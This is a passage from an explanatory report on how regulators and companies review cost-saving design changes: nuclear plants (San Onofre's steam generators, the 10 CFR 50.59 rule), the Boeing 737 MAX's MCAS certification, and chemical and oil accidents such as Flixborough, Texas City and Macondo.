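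Licensees normally judge a modification's safety significance by the radiological harm it could cause if badly conceived or carried out. Proposals in the top category go to independent assessors within the company, then to a nuclear safety committee that includes outsiders, and then to the regulator for agreement. The company can approve lower-category modifications itself, with less checking.

Suppose the engineers calculate that the cheap pump will perform as well as the old one. In the United States, the change would probably screen out. A British licensee would ask what could happen if the calculation were wrong. If the error could lead to damaged fuel, the change would get a thorough review even though the engineers expected no effect. Of the IAEA's grounds for calling a change minor, the one about botched work is close to the British test, while the one that relies on an item's existing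 class could allow the mistake made at Three Mile Island.

The British approach takes more work because it sends many sound designs for deep review. It also depends on someone imagining the failure. But a reviewer can often tell that a part would be dangerous if it broke without knowing how it might break, and that is much easier to judge correctly than the size of a small increase in risk.

### Two changes made for money

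A power uprate lets an owner sell more electricity from the same reactor. The licence sets the maximum power, so every uprate needs a licence amendment, and the owner cannot use its own screening to avoid review.

The smallest uprates, of less than 2 percent, come from better measurement. Older safety analyses assumed that a reactor might be running at 102 percent of its licensed power because of errors in measuring the flow of water to the steam generators. If a new meter cuts the possible error to 0.4 percent, the owner can ask to run at 101.6 percent without exceeding the power assumed in the accident analysis. "Stretch" uprates, up to about 7 percent, use margins already in the design. Extended uprates go as high as 20 percent and usually require new turbines, pumps or transformers.

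The owner has to redo much of the safety analysis for a large uprate. Just after shutdown, a reactor produces heat equal to 6 or 7 percent of its earlier power, so raising the power also raises this heat proportionally. For a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, a 15 percent uprate adds about 30 megawatts for the emergency cooling system to remove. Engineers also recalculate the pressure in the containment building after a pipe break, the radiation doses from accidents, and the wear and vibration that faster steam and water would cause. NRC staff review the application and publish a safety evaluation, and members of the public can ask for a hearing. The NRC has aimed to complete its reviews in times ranging from about six months for the smallest uprates to 18 months for the largest.

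Even a full review can miss a problem. In 2002, a few months after the Quad Cities plant in Illinois began running at almost 18 percent higher power, the steam dryer in one of its reactors broke. The dryer removes water droplets from the steam before they reach the turbine, and the faster steam had made it vibrate. The dryer is not safety-related, but loose pieces of metal can damage or jam equipment that is. It cracked again the following year, and the NRC later required owners who wanted large uprates to provide detailed vibration analysis of their dryers.

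Fuel with more uranium-235, or fuel that stays in the core longer, saves money by letting a reactor run for 24 months between refuelling shutdowns instead of 18, or use fewer new fuel assemblies each time. US regulations are written for enrichment of no more than 5 percent, and the NRC has generally limited burnup to about 62 gigawatt-days per tonne of uranium in the most heavily used rods. Analysts have to show that richer fuel cannot start a chain reaction in storage or transport. For higher burnup, they study how the cladding corrodes, how much gas builds up inside it, and whether the pellets would crumble and spill out if the cladding burst in an accident.

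Approval of a new fuel design comes in steps. The manufacturer asks the NRC to approve the design and the methods for analysing it, and the review typically takes a year or two. Utilities put a few test assemblies in a working reactor, where they may stay for several years. Each utility then applies for an amendment for its own plant. It needs this amendment before it can handle ordinary refuelling under 10 CFR 50.59, using the approved methods and staying within the approved limits. An NRC record of comments on the industry's guidance makes clear that a utility cannot avoid these steps by describing a new fuel design as maintenance. The RBMK became less stable the longer its fuel stayed in, and it lacked a control like the limit on burnup.

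### San Onofre's steam generators

Units 2 and 3 of the San Onofre nuclear plant, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego, each had two steam generators, heat exchangers about 20 metres tall. In each generator, hot, radioactive water from the reactor flowed through thousands of thin tubes and boiled the clean water around them. The steam drove the turbine. If a tube broke, radioactive water could leak into the steam and from there out of the plant.

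By 2001 the original tubes were wearing out. Southern California Edison, the main owner, expected to spend about $680 million on replacements, and in 2004 it gave the contract to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. In June 2006 Edison told the NRC that it planned to use 10 CFR 50.59.

The new generators were the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but their tubes were made of an alloy that resists corrosion better and conducts heat about 10 percent less well. To compensate, Mitsubishi increased the tubes' total surface area by 11 percent and fitted 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. The bars that held the tubes in place were also different.

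Edison's engineers concluded at the screening stage that only three items needed evaluation, all changes in calculation methods. They marked the first seven criteria "N/A" and decided that none of the three items met the eighth. Edison applied for amendments to its technical specifications, on matters such as tube inspection, but not for approval of the new design as a whole. This was normal. By 2014, according to the inspector general, 53 of the 65 US plants with steam generators had replaced them under 10 CFR 50.59, and six had done so after getting an amendment.

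Three NRC inspectors, one still in training, looked at Edison's paperwork in 2009 and found no problems. The inspector mainly responsible for the steam generators was on roughly his second inspection of this kind and remembered spending two or three days on them.

On 31 January 2012, after the Unit 3 generators had run for about 11 months, one of them began to leak. Operators shut the reactor down, and the estimated dose to the public was negligible. But tubes had worn severely by rubbing against each other, and eight failed pressure tests, so they might have burst in some accidents. About 160 tubes in each Unit 3 generator had this type of wear. Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling, and inspectors found only two such tubes there.

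Engineers call the cause fluid-elastic instability. When one tube moves, it alters the flow around it, and the altered flow pushes neighbouring tubes. Water damps the motion, but above a critical speed the flow supplies more energy than the damping removes, and the vibration suddenly grows. The steam near the top of San Onofre's generators was unusually fast and dry, so it pushed the tubes harder and damped their motion less. The tubes could also slide in a direction that the support bars did not control. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Root Cause Analysis Report for tube wear* traces the difference between the units to more precise manufacturing of the parts for Unit 3. Everyone involved considered the added precision an improvement, but as a result the bars pressed on the tubes with only about half as much force as in Unit 2.

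**Did the rule affect the design?** Edison stated in its specification that it intended to use 10 CFR 50.59, and Mitsubishi says this constrained the design. Mitsubishi also says that a joint team knew the steam would be drier than in earlier models and considered several ways of making it wetter, but rejected them all, partly because they might have made the generators harder to justify under the rule. Southern California Edison (2013) replied that it had never rejected a proposed change to the steam conditions on those grounds, and that Mitsubishi had repeatedly assured it that the design was sound. Both companies had a lot of money at stake in who was blamed. Their statements could both be true, since a team can drop an idea before anyone formally proposes it. If Mitsubishi's account is right, a wish to avoid regulatory review helped keep out changes that might have protected the tubes.

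NRC officials never agreed on whether Edison needed the agency's approval for its design changes. The NRC special inspection team's report, *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), concluded that Edison had properly reviewed the major changes under the rule, apart from two gaps concerning computer programs. The NRC later recorded a minor violation for one of those gaps. However, the inspector general's investigators found at least 14 changed methods of calculation that Edison had not listed in its screening, and concluded that there was "no assurance" the 2009 inspectors had been right. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the investigators that Edison should have applied for a license amendment, and that the NRC would not have approved the design. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he could not tell whether an amendment had been necessary.

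The NRC's staff responded in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). They planned better training and guidance but saw no need to change the rule. They thought the inspector general's criticisms had little to do with the technical cause of the degradation. They wrote that 10 CFR 50.59 is "not a process for verifying design adequacy", because a utility should have verified the design under separate quality-assurance rules before it starts screening. Edison had broken those rules by failing to properly check Mitsubishi's analysis of flow and vibration.

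This reading of the regulations is correct, but it also shows a flaw in them. The screening could only be as good as the design analysis, and before the generators went into service, the only outsiders who looked at that analysis were inspectors doing spot checks. Dapas and colleagues note that the threshold for NRC approval does not depend on how large or complex a change is. In Britain, the harm that burst tubes could do would probably have put the generators in a high category from the start.

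The eighth criterion did not lead the NRC to the faulty analysis, though it might have. Much of the official argument concerned Edison's switch between two stress-analysis programs whose results agreed to within 1 percent, but the serious errors were in Mitsubishi's calculation of how fast and how dry the steam would be. One inspector pointed out that the safety analysis report had never described the method used for that calculation in the old generators, so legally Edison could not have departed from it.

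An NRC review is less certain to have saved the plant than the former deputy head believed. Nobody had seen this form of vibration in this type of nuclear steam generator before, and designers could ignore it under a Japanese engineering guideline. Mitsubishi argues that even correct figures for the steam would have shown an acceptable margin against the vibration that designers did check for. But when an NRC researcher ran his own model after the leak, his results did not match those from the design. A reviewer who had done that in 2006 would at least have had reason to ask why the steam was so dry.

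Edison asked to restart Unit 2 at 70 percent power for five months. In May 2013 a panel of NRC judges ruled that the process for deciding this amounted to a licence amendment, which would have opened the way to a public hearing. On 7 June, with neither reactor having run for more than 16 months, Edison announced that it would close both for good. (The NRC's commissioners later vacated the ruling because the closure had made it moot.)

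### US rules since the 2025 executive order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise all its regulations. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the agency had nine months to propose new rules and 18 months, until November 2026, to complete them.

The NRC has finished some of its rule changes. A rule published on 3 November 2026 sets deadlines for disputed licensing cases. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), hearings on licence amendments will generally follow a 12-month schedule, and those on measurement and stretch uprates will move faster. Another new rule lets companies reuse safety data from reactor projects run by the energy and defence departments. Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) notes that the NRC also issued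 a final rule in November on its independent safety advisory committee. As part of a separate proposal, the agency is seeking comments on how fuel-cycle plants control changes.

The NRC released its proposal to amend 10 CFR 50.59 on 1 July 2026, as part of a 553-page package. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes two amendments to the section. Utilities could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also adopt new calculation methods without the NRC review now required, if they had an acceptable programme for testing those methods and measuring their uncertainty. Other parts of the package would make it easier to license fuel above 5 percent enrichment and would end NRC oversight of some suppliers. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh,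 said in July that he hoped to bring a final version before the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The present eight criteria apply until the NRC adopts that version.

Nieh argues that the package is needed because the regulations have fallen behind both technology and the country's need for electricity, and contain "unnecessary conservatism". The NRC estimates that the package could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion. Supporters of the data-sharing rule, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor company Valar Atomics, called the traditional licensing routes slow and expensive, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

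Critics doubt that the NRC can go faster without missing things. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most experienced people. Lyman, writing before the July proposal, argued that the whole revision was meant to weaken safety standards. His main example is a cost-driven choice in new designs to leave out the conventional containment building. In March 2026 the NRC gave TerraPower a construction permit for a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming without one, having accepted that other features could do the same job. Lyman objects that the evidence for those features comes mostly from calculations, and that containment is meant to protect people if the calculations are wrong.

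San Onofre gives some support to both sides. The present rule on methods directed attention to two computer programs that agreed with each other, and serious testing might have done more good by exposing the errors in Mitsubishi's program. Numerical risk estimates would probably not have helped, because analysts can only assign a probability to a failure they have thought of. The plan to reduce oversight of suppliers is harder to defend from this case, since a supplier made the faulty calculation and the utility's checks did not catch it.

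## How did the wish to avoid pilot retraining affect the review of the Boeing 737 MAX?

Boeing promised airlines that pilots of its older 737s could fly the 737 MAX without simulator training. The promise gave the company a reason to present new flight-control software, called MCAS, as a small addition to an old system. The officials who set the training requirements never fully understood what MCAS could do. The software played a central part in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Other weaknesses in the review had less to do with the promise, particularly an assumption about how quickly pilots react, which came from standard industry practice.

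### The price of simulator training

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011 it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead, after American Airlines warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Updating the 737 saved time and money, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

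Airlines also wanted to save on training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, grades the training that pilots need to move between related models from A to E. Level A can be as little as a printed handout, and Level B can be a computer course. Boeing's chief engineer on the MAX told the committee that keeping training to Level B, with no simulator, was a "design objective". In December 2011, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have totaled between $200 million and $391 million.

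This objective influenced other design decisions. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one, as on Boeing's 787. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might lead to simulator training. In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA did not decide until August 2016, when it provisionally agreed to Level B training, which it estimated would take about two hours.

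### What MCAS did

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wing. In some conditions, this position tended to push the nose up. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Regulations require the control column to get steadily harder to pull as the aircraft approaches that point. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) restored this feel by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

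MCAS was therefore a safety feature that a cost-driven choice had made necessary. Its purpose did not earn it a thorough review.

The MCAS software relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The 737 has a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight.

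Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. The system activated only when sensors detected both a steep angle and a strong turning force, and it could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds after test flights showed that the aircraft also behaved badly near a stall there. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so the engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. They also dropped the requirement for a strong turning force, so one faulty sensor could now trigger a much stronger system.

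MCAS could also act repeatedly. If a pilot corrected the stabilizer with the electric trim switches on the control column, MCAS reset and could move the stabilizer again five seconds later. On older 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabilizer from driving the nose down. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that cutoff when MCAS was active. Pilots moving from the older aircraft had no way of knowing about this change.

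### The hazard rating and the four-second pilot

Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and more severe failures must be rarer. A hazardous failure should happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres.

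The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, questions how Boeing met the hazardous target. Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by the probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range, which it put at 1 in 1,000. The system's own failure probability therefore only had to be

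10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

or 1 in 10,000. The panel did not consider this a standard approach. In its view, the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing which test flights to make.

The ratings also depended on pilots correcting the problem quickly. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a failure and three to react, and Boeing used this as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

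4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

The redesign made this assumption much more important. The original MCAS would have reached its 0.6-degree limit in about two seconds, before the pilot was assumed to respond. A slower response would have let the aircraft dive for longer but would not have left the pilot with more stabilizer movement to correct. The 2016 version needed about nine seconds to reach 2.5 degrees, so a pilot who took nine seconds to respond instead of four faced more than twice as much movement.

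Boeing had evidence that pilots could need more than four seconds to respond to an unwanted activation. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". At least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 included this finding. Boeing told the House committee that it had no record of giving any of them to the FAA and that it had not been required to.

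The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the reaction times the FAA assumed for pilots. It cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even when they expected the event. A test pilot knows which failure is coming, but an airline pilot may first have to work out which of several alarms matters.

After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. This seems harder to defend than the original four-second assumption, which followed the guidance at the time.

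### Which reviewers did not know

The clearest evidence that training costs affected the review is in the minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013. Staff were concerned that calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it as an addition to the speed trim system, which already adjusted the stabilizer on older 737s. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

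On 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved the stronger version of MCAS. Within hours, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

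The FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully understand what MCAS did. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

Some people inside Boeing also lacked important information. The chief project engineer, one of the two managers who approved the redesign, told the committee he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

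The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and its pilots had tested it in flight. But according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing gave fragments of information about it to groups that did not work together. The panel believes that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabilizer. That paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column.

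### The changed product rule

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and has approved later models as amendments to that certificate. Under the changed product rule (14 CFR § 21.101), a manufacturer must show that each significant change, and every area it affects, meets current regulations. Unaffected areas can stay under older regulations. The manufacturer can also ask for an exception if a newer requirement would not materially improve safety or would be impractical.

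In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a significant change, so current rules applied unless Boeing qualified for an exception. Boeing's application listed 201 significant differences from the previous model. As under 10 CFR 50.59, the review depended heavily on how the company described its own changes.

One exception concerned cockpit alerts. Since 1982 most new airliners have had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 had no such system, and its alerts did not meet the current regulation. Boeing warned in a June 2012 presentation that full compliance would threaten the programme's budget and schedule and have a "significant impact" on training. It proposed arguing that the cost was out of proportion to the safety benefit, and asking the finance staff how to "structure our cost story". The FAA accepted the argument. Some experts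 think a modern alerting system might have reduced the confusion in both accidents.

The rule also left the angle-of-attack sensors out of the review, because Boeing had not changed them and none of its changes affected how they worked. But MCAS had given errors in those sensors a new consequence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends that reviewers look at "areas affecting a change" as well as areas affected by it. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rule, which worked well for separate changes but poorly for their combined effects.

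### Certification by the manufacturer's employees

US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. Most other aviation regulators do something similar, because companies have specialists that governments lack. The FAA initially kept 58 of the MAX programme's 93 certification plans and gave the other 35 to Boeing's authorised staff, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, 2020), which the US transportation secretary commissioned. The FAA handed over the flight control system, including MCAS, only after several years of review.

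Authorised employees asked some of the right questions about MCAS. In 2015 one asked whether a single sensor failure could affect it. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, one raised concerns about repeated activations and false sensor readings. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the FAA never heard about them. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

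The House committee blames a conflict of interest built into the system of delegating review work to Boeing's employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review is less critical of delegation, which it thinks can be safe with enough oversight, but it found that the FAA office responsible for Boeing may have had too few experienced engineers. Both explanations fit the evidence. Taking the work away from Boeing's employees would not have solved the problem by itself, because the FAA had kept the review of the flight controls for years and still did not understand MCAS.

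### Two crashes, several explanations

On 28 October 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard.

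That December, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

In 2019, Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. Several concerned the design: assumptions about how pilots would respond, reliance on a single sensor, the lack of information about MCAS, and a sensor-disagreement alert that did not work on most MAX aircraft. Others concerned maintenance, including a Florida repair shop's miscalibration of the sensor. The investigators also criticised the crew's flying and communication, and noted that the pilots had shown similar weaknesses in training.

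Ethiopia's final report, in 2022, blamed the aircraft almost entirely. It named MCAS as the probable cause and attributed the false sensor readings to electrical faults dating from production. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS but thought a bird had probably knocked off part of the sensor. American and French investigators objected that the report said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at takeoff power. The crew did cut electrical power to the stabilizer, but at such high speed the manual trim wheel was very hard to turn. They restored the electrical power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

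The crews' mistakes do not excuse the design, because Boeing had counted on pilots to correct MCAS failures. The Lion Air pilots had to do so without knowing the system existed. The Ethiopian crew had more information, but neither pilot had practised handling an MCAS failure in a simulator.

### Reforms since the crashes

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the column. Pilots must also train in a simulator. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the largest possible rebate to Southwest.

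In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and to keep those details up to date. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and it cannot delegate work on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about pilots. The law also directed the agency to work with foreign regulators on reforming amended certificates. The FAA (2022) published a plan that covered delegation and amended certificates.

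These reforms have been slow and incomplete. An expert panel that the law created reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its authorised staff had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them. A 2024 rule requires manufacturers to run formal safety management systems, but existing companies have until 2027 to comply. The 2020 law also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerts after December 2022. That month Congress exempted the last two MAX models, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet.

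The FAA's system safety rule took effect in September 2024, more than 20 years after an advisory group had recommended the changes. It makes the standards for analysing failures more consistent across an aircraft's systems and is stricter about hidden faults that leave an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. The rule's requirement that no single failure cause a catastrophe might not have stopped the original MCAS, because Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation as catastrophic. That rating depended on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, so the 2020 law's requirement to check such assumptions may do more to prevent a similar mistake. The rule also left section 21.101 unchanged, so the maker of a derivative aircraft can still ask for an exception from a newer standard.

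### Do derivatives carry proven safety forward?

The Special Committee asked experts whether certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer, and reported that all of them said no. A new certificate would have required rechecking many parts that had not changed. The flight control system that Boeing modified had accumulated 200 million flight hours. Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says* reported the committee's broader conclusion that derivative aircraft are not inherently less safe than new designs. Senator Maria Cantwell replied that the committee's report "falls short", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* (2020).

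Good evidence supports part of the defence. Years of service can reveal faults that no analysis predicts, and pilots who switch between similar cockpits have fewer differences to remember. A new certificate also does not guarantee safety. The FAA certified the 787 as a new design in 2011, and regulators grounded it in 2013 after batteries caught fire. Investigators found that both Boeing's safety assessment and the FAA's review had missed the worst effects of a battery failure. A review of the MAX as a new design would probably have relied on the same assumption about reaction times.

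But a new aircraft would have made some difference. It would have had to meet the current rule on crew alerts unless the FAA granted an exemption, and there would have been much less reason to describe MCAS as part of an older system.

The 200 million hours also cover only the older aircraft, which did not have MCAS. They can show how often an angle-of-attack sensor fails, but not what happens when MCAS acts on a false reading. The Special Committee accepted part of this point when it called for more review of how changed and unchanged parts interact, and of the combined effect of multiple changes on the crew. For the MAX, that would have meant testing airline pilots in a simulator with a failed sensor and all the alarms it set off. Boeing told the FAA it had not done this before certification.

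## How do chemical plants, oil wells and buildings control changes made to save money?

Chemical plants in the United States must review most changes before making them, whatever the reason, but they can approve the changes themselves. In England, builders of tall residential blocks now need a regulator's approval for important changes during construction. Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico had procedures for managing changes in 2010, but BP did not apply them to several late decisions before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The weak point in all three industries is a substitute that people regard as equivalent to the original.

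### The bypass pipe at Flixborough

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in the east of England, made a raw material for nylon. In one section, cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed through six large reactors at 155°C and high pressure. On 27 March 1974 the fifth reactor began to leak, and the next morning managers found a crack nearly two metres long. They decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart the plant.

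The crack itself came from a makeshift repair. Mundy explains in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that workers had dealt with an earlier small leak by spraying cooling water on the outside of the reactor. The water contained nitrates, which made the steel crack.

*The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the report of the official court of inquiry, describes how the bypass was made. The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. Engineers checked that it could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size would hold the pressure. But each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before it, so the pipe needed bends. At each end it joined a set of bellows, flexible sections that allow pipework to expand.

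Liquid under pressure pushes on the bellows with a force equal to the pressure times the area. For a 28-inch opening, that is about

8.8 kg/cm² × 3,970 cm² ≈ 35,000 kg

or 35 tonnes. The court put it at 38 tonnes, since the bellows were somewhat wider than the opening. The two ends of the pipe were at different heights, so the forces on them did not line up. Together they tried to turn the pipe and pushed the bellows sideways, which bellows are not designed to withstand.

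Nobody at Nypro calculated this or looked at the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned against this arrangement unless the pipe had proper support. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody pressure-tested the pipe before fitting it. The pipe was finished by the evening of 29 March, the day after the meeting.

On 1 June the bypass failed. The escaping cyclohexane exploded and killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. Researchers still disagree about what triggered the failure. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* describes a later theory that water mixed with the hot cyclohexane and caused a sudden rise in pressure. Experiments for the British safety regulator showed that this was possible. Even if this theory is right, the bypass was still a mistake, because nobody knew how much pressure it could take.

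The court cleared everyone of knowingly taking a risk to resume production. But it had "no doubt" that the wish to restart had led them to overlook the danger of running the other reactors without examining them. It also found that this wish was largely why they treated the bypass as a routine plumbing job. The works engineer had left earlier in the year, and nobody on site had both the training and the authority to object. A rule against deliberately trading safety for production would therefore not have stopped the bypass. The court recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain every modification to the same standards as the original plant.

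### What US law requires before a change

Chemical engineers call this discipline "management of change", a concept that Mundy says was not widely appreciated in 1974. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace safety regulator, made it a legal duty with a rule to prevent catastrophic releases of highly hazardous chemicals. The rule took effect in May 1992 (OSHA, 1992).

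The duty is in paragraph (l) of 29 CFR 1910.119, which appears in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. An employer needs written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to buildings or other facilities that affect a hazardous process. Before any such change, the procedures must make sure that someone has considered:

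- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes needed in operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it.

At Flixborough, the first item would have drawn attention to the missing calculations, and the last would have shown that nobody on site was qualified to approve the bypass pipe. The fourth would have set a time limit on its use. OSHA's guidance warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody monitors them.

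The employer must also train the affected workers before restarting the process, and update the plant's safety information. Under the guidance, a checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a hazard study and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. A typical form records the purpose of the change, but a cost-saving purpose doesn't affect how much review the change gets.

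Unlike 10 CFR 50.59 for nuclear plants, OSHA's rule sets no threshold above which a change needs government approval. A chemical company can authorise even a very dangerous change itself, as long as it follows its procedures.

The main exemption is for a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Without it, a plant would have to review every new bolt. But the exemption is safe only if the specification is detailed enough. For example, a buyer might find a cheaper gasket made of a different rubber. If the specification names the rubber, the new gasket is a change. If it gives only the size and pressure rating, the buyer may think the gasket is exempt, even though the chemical in the pipe would dissolve it. The guidance lists new materials of construction as changes, but that helps only if someone notices that the material is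 different.

### An identical drum at Texas City

A replacement can also match a specification that was never safe enough. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while starting it up. Relief valves released hot, flammable liquid into a blowdown drum, whose stack opened to the air instead of leading to a flare that would burn the vapour. Liquid shot out of the stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

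The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate the industry, found that the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, had replaced the 1950s drum with an identical one in 1997, though safer systems were available. In 2002 BP engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. The identical drum met the old specification, so it was exempt from review. Connecting it to a flare would have counted as a change and required a review. In this case the rule put a greater burden on the safety improvement than on the cheaper choice.

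The board also found that cost-cutting had weakened safety at the refinery. It asked OSHA to extend the rule to mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts. OSHA left the rule unchanged but issued a memorandum in 2009. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, says that under the memorandum these organisational changes need review if they affect the chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities that the rule already covers. The firm's lawyer guessed that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel managers had read the memorandum.

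Paragraph (l) was still in force in August 2026, and OSHA has made little progress on updating the wider rule. OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking* traces the effort to a 2013 order by President Obama, followed by a request for information that year, a small-business panel in 2016 and a public meeting in 2022. J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reports that the agency moved the revision to its list of long-term actions in September 2025. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* shows it still on that list, which means OSHA does not expect to act on it within a year.

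The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule to protect people who live near chemical plants. In February 2026 it proposed to drop or loosen parts of the rule that were due to take effect in May 2027 and to bring the rule closer to OSHA's, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. EPA (2026) argues that some of the requirements duplicate others and that no specific data show they reduce accidents. Such data would be hard to get, because serious accidents are rare at any one plant and nobody records those a review prevented.

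### Nine decisions at the Macondo well

OSHA's rule does not cover drilling oil and gas wells. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The blowout killed 11 people and released 4.9 million barrels of oil, according to Mother Jones' *BP Disaster was "Avoidable"* (2011).

The crew had almost finished their work on the well and were preparing to leave it for another rig to complete. They had lowered a steel pipe, called the casing, to the bottom, and the contractor Halliburton had pumped cement around it to keep the oil and gas in the rock. Until then, the weight of the drilling mud had held the oil and gas back. The crew began to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter.

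The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, listed nine decisions that had increased the risk and found that each had a less risky alternative available at the time.

| Decision | Did it save time? | Where people made it |
|---|---|---|
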